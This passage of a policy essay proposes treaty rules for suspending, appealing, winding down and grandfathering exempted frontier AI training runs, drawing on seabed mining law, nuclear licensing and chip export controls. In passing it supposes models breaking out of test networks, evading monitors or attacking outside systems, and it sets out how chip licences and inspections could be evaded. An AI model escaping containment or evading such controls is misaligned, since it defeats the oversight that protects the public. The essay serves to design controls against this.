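The Convention's voting rules have since changed. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* prevails over the 1982 text where the two conflict. Its annex, reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, makes consensus the general rule for decisions in the Authority's organs. The 1982 voting rules, including the 30-day limit, therefore serve better as a worked example than as a guide to how the Council decides today.

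The example suggests that an AI treaty should do nearly the opposite. A model that is breaking out of its test network can do damage before the representatives of 27 governments get their instructions, so one official should be able to start a suspension. Continuing the suspension should be harder than starting it, but a single objection shouldn't end it, especially one from the exemption holder's own government.

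The 1982 text has a better model in its rules for approving mining plans, under which states needed broad agreement to depart from the expert finding. If the Authority's technical commission recommended a plan and no member objected, the plan counted as approved. If a member objected and conciliation failed, the plan still went ahead unless the Council rejected it by consensus, not counting the states behind the application. If the commission didn't recommend the plan, approval took a three-quarters majority.

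An AI treaty could do the same for suspensions. If independent reviewers confirmed the danger, the suspension would continue unless ten Council members voted to lift it, so members could no longer end it by not attending the vote.

### What a seabed contractor can do

Seabed mining also shows how a treaty can give a company rights of its own. A mining company holds a contract with the Seabed Authority, and a sponsoring state has to ensure, within its legal system, that the company keeps to it. Under Annex III of the Convention, in the text published by the United Nations, the Authority may suspend or terminate the contractor's rights in only two situations:

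- the contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the contract's fundamental terms and the Authority's rules;
- it has failed to comply with a final binding decision of the body that settles its disputes.

For lesser violations, the Authority can impose fines in proportion to their seriousness. Except for emergency orders, it may not carry out a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court.

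These grounds are too narrow for a training exemption. An honest holder whose model learned to defeat every available form of containment would have committed no violation, so the treaty body could never end its exemption. A holder that falsified its logs once might also keep its exemption, because one violation isn't persistent. The seabed rules suit a business that operates for years and can be warned several times, whereas a training run could be over before the second warning.

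The contractor's legal position is more useful. The contractor can seek judicial remedies itself, and final rulings on its rights and obligations are enforceable in every member state. The Authority and the contractor are each liable for damage caused by their own wrongful acts. A training exemption could include all of this without becoming a contract. Making it a contract would create a new problem, because the Authority and the contractor can revise a seabed contract only if both agree. A treaty body needs to be able to require better security during a run even if the exemption holder doesn't want to pay for it.

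### Rival states as judges

Only a few countries can train frontier models, so a Council that votes on one country's run will include that country's competitors. It may also include the exemption holder's own state, which may want to protect the run.

The seabed Convention deals with competing interests partly by balancing them. The 1982 text reserved four of the Council's 36 seats for states chosen from the largest investors in seabed mining, and four for major exporters of the same minerals, which stood to lose if seabed mining succeeded. It also reserved seats for large consumers and for developing states with special interests, and filled half the Council by region. This balance makes it harder for one interest to win every vote, but it doesn't stop members from voting in their own interest.

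Excluding the holder's state from the vote, as in the mining-plan rule, is a reasonable minimum. In a 15-member Council, this leaves 14 voters, and ending an exemption would still take eight votes. The rule would work very badly in Scher and colleagues' two-member Council, where the United States and China would each be the sole judge of the other's runs. Excluding every state with a competing run would remove most of the countries that understand the technology, and the great powers would probably refuse to join a treaty with that rule.

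Council members also need to see the evidence to judge a disputed test, but that evidence may include training code that a rival would want. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the treaty body shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation, and every member then receives enough to judge for itself. A worrying test result isn't a violation, so the Council might have to vote without the details.

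A panel of independent experts would reduce both problems, because it could see the code under strict secrecy and give the Council only its conclusion. The Convention's rules for the board of the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, are a useful model for the panel's members. Board members serve in a personal capacity, may not take instructions from any government, and may not vote if they have a conflict of interest.

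Finding such people for AI would be harder. In a 2025 interview cited in the annotations to If Anyone Builds It's draft, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Many of them presumably work for likely holders or their competitors. More people can check a test than build a model, so the panel could also draw on academics, security researchers and former inspectors. Member states should agree on a list of perhaps 30 people before any dispute. If they chose the panel afterwards, a state could delay the case by rejecting one candidate after another.

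### Who should be able to appeal

Only states can use the dispute procedure in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. The procedure is designed for complaints against other states, so it is poorly suited to a complaint about the treaty body's own test. The Council would settle the dispute, although it appoints the Director-General and oversees the staff who made the decision.

A developer that holds an exemption should be able to appeal in its own name, not only through its government. Governments will sometimes take up a developer's case when asked, but the US government might drop a strong appeal in return for a trade concession, or because the developer had criticised the President. A small state might be afraid to offend the Council's larger members. Governments may object that companies will flood the panel with cases, but a moratorium would probably have only a dozen or so exemption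 holders.

States should also keep a right of appeal, including against a decision not to act. Suppose inspectors report that a model is evading its monitors, and the director, under pressure from the holder's government, declines to suspend the run. If only holders could appeal, the director could be challenged for halting a run but not for ignoring the danger. Any member state should be able to ask the panel to review the refusal within a few days. A state that repeatedly appealed without evidence could be made to pay the holder's costs.

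A state without a Council seat also needs a chance to speak when the Council considers a run by one of its developers. The 1982 seabed rules let such a state send a representative to take part in the discussion without voting. A 15-member Council would leave most countries without a seat.

Three people from the list could hear and decide a revocation case, and the director would present the evidence. A holder or a state could appeal once to five others from the list. The Council could overturn the final ruling only with ten votes, and national courts would have to enforce it, as they must enforce final rulings on seabed contracts. A national constitution might still allow a court to refuse if the developer had not received a fair hearing, which gives the treaty body another reason to provide one.

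### Whether the run continues during an appeal

Under the seabed rule, ordinary penalties wait until the contractor has used its remedies in court. Applied to AI, the same rule would often let the holder finish training before a revocation took effect. For example, if the panel revoked the exemption on day 50 and an appeal took two months, the run could end before the holder lost the appeal.

The opposite rule, under which the order always takes effect immediately, could make a successful appeal worthless if it took a year.

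A short deadline lowers the stakes of deciding whether training may continue during an appeal. The five appeal members could have 14 days to rule on the appeal, and could decide within the first 48 hours whether training may continue until then. As during the revocation hearing, that decision should depend on how dangerous further training would be. The treaty body shouldn't make it, because it has just argued that the exemption must end.

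If the holder wins after 14 idle days, it will have lost $33.6 million. Under the seabed Convention, the Authority would owe the actual amount of the damage, but only if it had acted wrongfully. An honest mistake by testers might not count as wrongful. A training treaty should therefore compensate an innocent holder even if the treaty body acted reasonably.

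## Stopping an unfinished run: wind-down, grandfathering and lapse

Engineers have to carry out an order to stop once it is final, or immediately if it is urgent enough. Suppose the order arrives on day 70 of the invented run. By then the holder has spent $168 million and the run has used about 9.7×10^25 FLOP. Each further hour of training adds 5.8×10^22 FLOP, almost six times the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require supervision.

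### Halting the cluster and securing the checkpoint

In an orderly stop, the engineers let the software finish its current batch, save a checkpoint and end the job. They also have to switch off automatic restarts, because large clusters routinely relaunch jobs that have died. If the model may be attacking outside systems, they should immediately cut the network and the computation and fall back on the last hourly checkpoint. Stopping during a save can corrupt the new checkpoint, so they should keep the previous one until inspectors have checked the new one. The inspectors then record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody has altered it.

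The holder will have other copies, perhaps at a backup site or with an outside testing laboratory. Inspectors can check the holder's list of copies against the storage and network logs. They need control of the network before the holder learns of the order, because copying is quick. If a model has a trillion weights and each needs 14 bytes of saved training state, a checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in under 20 minutes.

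Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. The simplest arrangement is therefore to keep the file on site, encrypted with a key split in half between the holder and the treaty body. It should stay there until the final decision, including any appeal, and nobody should open it except for tests that the decision requires. Deleting it earlier would destroy evidence and leave a holder that wins its appeal with nothing to resume.

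Inspectors also have to confirm that training has stopped at the original site and has not moved elsewhere. The first is fairly easy to confirm, because they can watch the power draw fall and the chips stand idle. If the holder is allowed to serve older models in the meantime, the treaty body could limit the bandwidth between chips, since training needs far more of it than running a finished model does.

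Other sites are harder to check. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to complete the run's last 30 days of training, but it could perform 10^23 FLOP of post-training in three days. Inspectors should therefore worry more about brief post-training on a stolen or undeclared copy of the model than about someone secretly completing the run.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training from power, network and chip-use data with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when operators spread training across several cloud providers. Inspectors would also need to visit the holder's other data centres and examine its cloud accounts.

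None of this requires new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest readiness rating to inspections, continuous monitoring and data-centre controls. It gives its lowest to mechanisms built into the chips, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. Those mechanisms would matter most where the holder refuses to stop or its government shuts inspectors out.

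### Chip licences that have to be renewed

A chip licence is a digital permission without which a chip slows down or stops. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into three parts: a signed licence file that allows a certain amount of work, a meter on the chip that counts the work done, and a throttle that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. To stop a run, the authority declines to issue the next licence.

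*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version that would be hard to defeat. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential function, such as addition or data routing. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance, which then falls with every operation. The function stops when the allowance reaches zero, which also happens whenever the chip loses power. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 percent of a large AI chip.

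This design stops chips by default because an "off" signal may never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building. The length of the licence determines how quickly an order takes effect. If the holder of the invented run renewed its licences just before the order, one-day licences would let it perform another 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which is more than MIRI's ceiling for a whole run. One-week licences would let it perform 9.7×10^24, and thirty-day licences would let it finish. But if licences were very short, a failure at the licensing office would idle the cluster, costing $100,000 an hour. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection.

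Licences could also enforce some conditions of an exemption. The treaty body could give each of the 40,000 chips an allowance of 3.5×10^21 FLOP, so that the run would stop at its authorised total without anyone having to detect an overrun. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on a chip reporting its location or activity. In the design described in Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a separate processor sealed in with the chip could require a licence only for computations above a chosen size. Smaller jobs could then continue, which would answer the objection in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) that shutting down a whole chip also disrupts unrelated work on the same system.

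A licence can't prevent the use of a checkpoint that has already been moved off site, unless every chip able to run it also needs a licence. It also gives great power to whoever holds the signing keys. Petrie would guard against theft of the keys by requiring several parties to sign together. If those parties were the United States and China, either could stop the other's exempt run by failing to sign, without issuing an order, giving reasons or holding a hearing. A treaty should require the signatories to keep renewing the licence until someone with authority to suspend the run has done so.

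### How far the technology has got

Licensing of this kind exists commercially on a small scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain chip functions, but they call research on licensing AI hardware "nascent". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, might add licences to existing AI chips. It considers this very unlikely to be secure against a state, though cameras and other tamper detection could help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also doubts the security features of current and next-generation chips, and warns that correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

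Stronger designs are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even then, older chips without the controls would remain in use for a long time. A holder that lost its licences could move its checkpoint to those chips.

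American policy in late 2026 was mostly about locating chips. Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips and already covered more than 100,000, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported chips. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law.

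Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would not let anyone switch a chip off. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Knowing where chips are would help inspectors search for a second training site, but a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely on people in the data centre to stop the run.

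### Four rules applied on day 70

The treaty body also has to decide how much more training, if any, the holder may do. It can order the run to stop immediately or at the next checkpoint, when the software makes its next scheduled save. It can also let the holder finish the run, either under new restrictions (supervised completion) or under the old terms (full grandfathering).

| Rule | Further training | Cost to the holder | What exists afterwards |
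|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | None | Up to $100,000 of lost work | The last hourly checkpoint |
| Next checkpoint | Up to 5.8×10^22 FLOP | Up to $100,000 of computing | A checkpoint with no lost work |
| Supervised completion | Up to 4.1×10^25 FLOP | $72 million, plus supervision | A finished model under new restrictions |
| Full grandfathering | 4.1×10^25 FLOP, plus any later training the old terms allow | $72 million or more | A finished model under the old terms |

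The first two rules are nearly the same when the software saves a checkpoint every hour. If it saves once a day, waiting for the next checkpoint could allow another 1.4×10^24 FLOP of training. The order should therefore require the run to stop "at the next checkpoint or within one hour, whichever comes first".

Completion is supervised only if inspectors can still stop the run. They should test new checkpoints every few days, and the holder should need approval to add chips or change the training code. The treaty body can also permit only part of the remaining work. For example, if the last ten days of the run are reinforcement learning, the holder could finish pre-training on day 90, at a further cost of $48 million, and apply separately for the reinforcement learning.

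Full grandfathering is the hardest option to control, because the old terms may have been written when nobody expected the problem. It makes sense when a new rule has little to do with danger, such as a different format for compute reports.

### Matching the rule to the ground

If the model is breaking out of its test network, or there is a credible sign that someone is stealing the weights, the run should stop immediately, even if an hour's work is lost. If inspectors have confirmed a worrying test result but the containment is sound, the run can continue to the next checkpoint, and a clean save there will give them the newest version to test.

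If a breach can be repaired, the run should normally stop at the next checkpoint and restart after the repair. A holder whose only fault is late reports can continue under closer supervision.

Supervised completion suits a holder who has done nothing wrong and whose run no longer fits the rules but is no more dangerous than before, as when governments lower a compute limit in exchange for a trade concession. If they lowered the limit because of new evidence of danger, the last 30 days of training could add to the capability that worried them.

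A holder that lied to get its exemption has the weakest claim to finish its run, even if it can argue that stopping on day 70 would waste a nearly finished medical model and punish patients who did nothing wrong. If the treaty body lets it finish, the holder gets everything it lied to obtain, and its only penalty is whatever fine follows. Supervision would also rely on records from a company that has already falsified them.

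Such a holder should be allowed only to shut down safely, not to continue training. It may save the checkpoint, keep its security staff at work and preserve its logs, because these steps protect the public and the evidence. The patients' interest is a reason to keep the checkpoint intact until the final decision, but not to train it further. If a holder instead made an honest mistake, and the treaty body would have granted the exemption on the true facts, supervised completion is reasonable.

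### Transitions in virology, chipmaking and the FRONTIER Act

Governments have stopped or restricted unfinished work before, and three examples show how much depends on the length of the activity.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause lasted until December 2017.

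Like grandfathering, the virus pause treated unfinished work differently from new work, but it relied on persuasion to pause the unfinished work. Persuasion works poorly on a company that has already paid for its chips. The exception for urgent need would be useful in a training treaty, for instance if a run were close to producing a tool against a spreading epidemic. In 2014, though, the agencies that paid for the research also decided on the exceptions. A treaty should give that decision to someone with no stake in the run.

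The second example concerns chip plants in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The plants had "validated end-user" status, which let them receive American chipmaking equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. At the end of August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect on 31 December, 120 days later. The department said it intended to grant licences for keeping the existing plants running, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

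The distinction between continuing and expanding carries over well to supervised completion, in which a holder could finish the approved run but not enlarge it. The 120-day notice period carries over poorly, because a developer that began the invented 100-day run on the day of the notice would finish with 20 days to spare. For a plant with a 20-year life, 120 days is under 2 percent of that life. The same share of a 100-day run is less than two days.

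The third is the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let an official raise, but not lower, the amount of computing at which its duties begin. The change would take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising from then on. A higher threshold would relieve developers of duties, and the delay would postpone that relief instead of protecting them from a new burden, so the bill is a poor precedent for a right to finish a run under old rules.

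If a treaty nevertheless copied the 180 days for a lower compute ceiling, a developer with an exemption could wait 79 days after the announcement, start a 100-day run and still finish in time. The phrase about later obligations would also leave it unclear what happens to an unfinished run, because a duty to get approval before training arises once, at the start, while a duty to stay below a limit arguably arises again every day. A treaty should state which of its rules apply to runs in progress.

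### Fairness and the money already spent

The holder's best argument for finishing is that it relied on a permission and kept its side of the bargain. It will also point to the $168 million it has spent. That money is gone under all four rules, so it can't by itself be a reason to continue. What matters on day 70 is the value of finishing compared with the remaining cost. If the finished model would be worth $200 million and the checkpoint is worth nothing, completion gains the holder:

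$200 million − $72 million = $128 million

On day 10, with $216 million still to pay, finishing the same run would lose $16 million. It is reasonable to treat a nearly finished run more generously than a new one, because less remains to be paid for the same result.

The treaty body has to weigh that gain against the danger. If the feared incident would cause $10 billion in harm, finishing the run is worth the risk only when it raises the probability of the incident by less than about 1.3 percentage points. Like the calculation for emergency halts, this one depends on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely. It also leaves out any benefit to people other than the holder, which could be large for a medical model.

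Fairness to the holder doesn't settle whether training should continue, because the treaty body can stop the run and compensate an innocent holder, who is then no worse off. The argument for completion must depend on what the world would lose without the model, and on whether developers would still attempt useful exempt runs if they expected to be stopped near the end. A reliable promise of compensation would address much of the second concern.

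### Starting early and dangerous skills that come late

Grandfathering also encourages developers to start runs before a rule takes effect. If every run that has begun by a certain date may finish, a developer can spend $100,000 on one hour of training and secure the right to complete a $240 million run. Holders would start before their safety tests were ready, and the rule would cause a burst of training even though it was meant to reduce it.

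The cut-off should therefore be the day the treaty body announces the proposal, not the day the new rule takes effect. Grandfathering could also cover only runs that had used, say, half of their authorised compute by that day. But a holder that expected such a rule might add chips to reach the halfway mark sooner, so the exemption should fix the number of chips in advance. Any cut-off will be harsh on a holder that started in good faith a day too late, which is another reason to offer compensation.

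The argument that a run is "70 percent finished" can also mislead, because the figure measures compute, and a model's dangerous skills need not grow in proportion to compute. Pre-training may give the model broad knowledge of software, while reinforcement learning in the last ten days teaches it to plan and carry out an attack. Tests that find no dangerous skills on day 70 would then be weak evidence about the model on day 100. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting post-training as a capacity that governments may need, distinct from restricting training or use.

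Ten days of reinforcement learning on the hypothetical cluster would be about 140 times the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. But a ten-minute session would fall just below the draft's oversight threshold. If a run were stopped on day 70, the exemption holder could therefore argue that a ten-minute session on the checkpoint was a new, unregulated run.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model uses a better count, which adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. A treaty that did the same would treat the ten-minute session as part of a run of nearly 10^26 FLOP, and the holder would need permission for it. For supervised completion, the treaty body should approve the end of pre-training and the start of reinforcement learning separately, with a full set of tests between them.

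### Lapse and the Indian Point reactors

An exemption can also run out while training is unfinished. Suppose it lasts 100 days, but a faulty cooling system delays the start of training by 30 days. The exemption then expires on day 70 of training, even though nobody has accused the holder of anything and there is no new evidence of danger. The holder needs an extension to finish, which raises the question of whether training may continue while the treaty body considers the request.

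American law often lets a licensed activity continue while an application to renew the licence is pending. Under section 558(c) of Title 5, which also gives licence holders a chance to correct a breach, a licence for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency has finally decided the holder's timely and sufficient renewal application. The rule protects a business that has done everything required of it from closing because officials are slow.

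Renewing the licences of two reactors at the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, took more than eleven years. The operator, Entergy, applied in April 2007. The Unit 2 licence was due to expire in September 2013 and the Unit 3 licence in December 2015. New York State and environmental groups contested the renewals, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not grant them until September 2018. By then, Unit 2 had operated for almost five years past its licence's original expiry date. Entergy closed Unit 2 in April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later, under a settlement with the state.

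The rule worked tolerably for a reactor because even a late refusal in 2018 would have stopped Unit 2 and spared the public the risk of its later years. Inspectors also supervised the plant throughout. But a training run can finish before a refusal arrives. If the holder of an exemption applies on day 60 of a 100-day run and the treaty body takes 45 days to decide, the refusal arrives on day 105. By then the holder will have a finished model, having performed 4.1×10^25 FLOP after its exemption was due to expire.

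A treaty should specify whether a run with a planned end is an activity "of a continuing nature", because a lawyer could argue that it isn't. A request for more time to finish the approved training is a renewal, but a request for a higher compute limit is a new request, and the holder should wait for an answer before training beyond the old limit.

The opposite rule, under which training always stops on the expiry date, would let the treaty body end a run by doing nothing. Deadlines can prevent both abuses. The Commission's rules protect a reactor only if the operator applies at least five years before expiry. For a run of 100 days, applying 20 days before expiry would be early enough if the treaty body had to decide within 15 days. A holder that applied late would have to stop training on the expiry date. If the treaty body missed its deadline, training could continue for up to seven days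 under inspectors' control, which would add at most 9.7×10^24 FLOP. After that the run would pause at a checkpoint, and the treaty body would pay for the idle chips.

Such an extension should not protect the holder from suspension or revocation if a new danger appears in the meantime. When an exemption lapses, only the permission to train should end. The duties to guard the checkpoint, keep the logs and admit inspectors must continue, or the holder would have a powerful unfinished model and no conditions on how to keep it.
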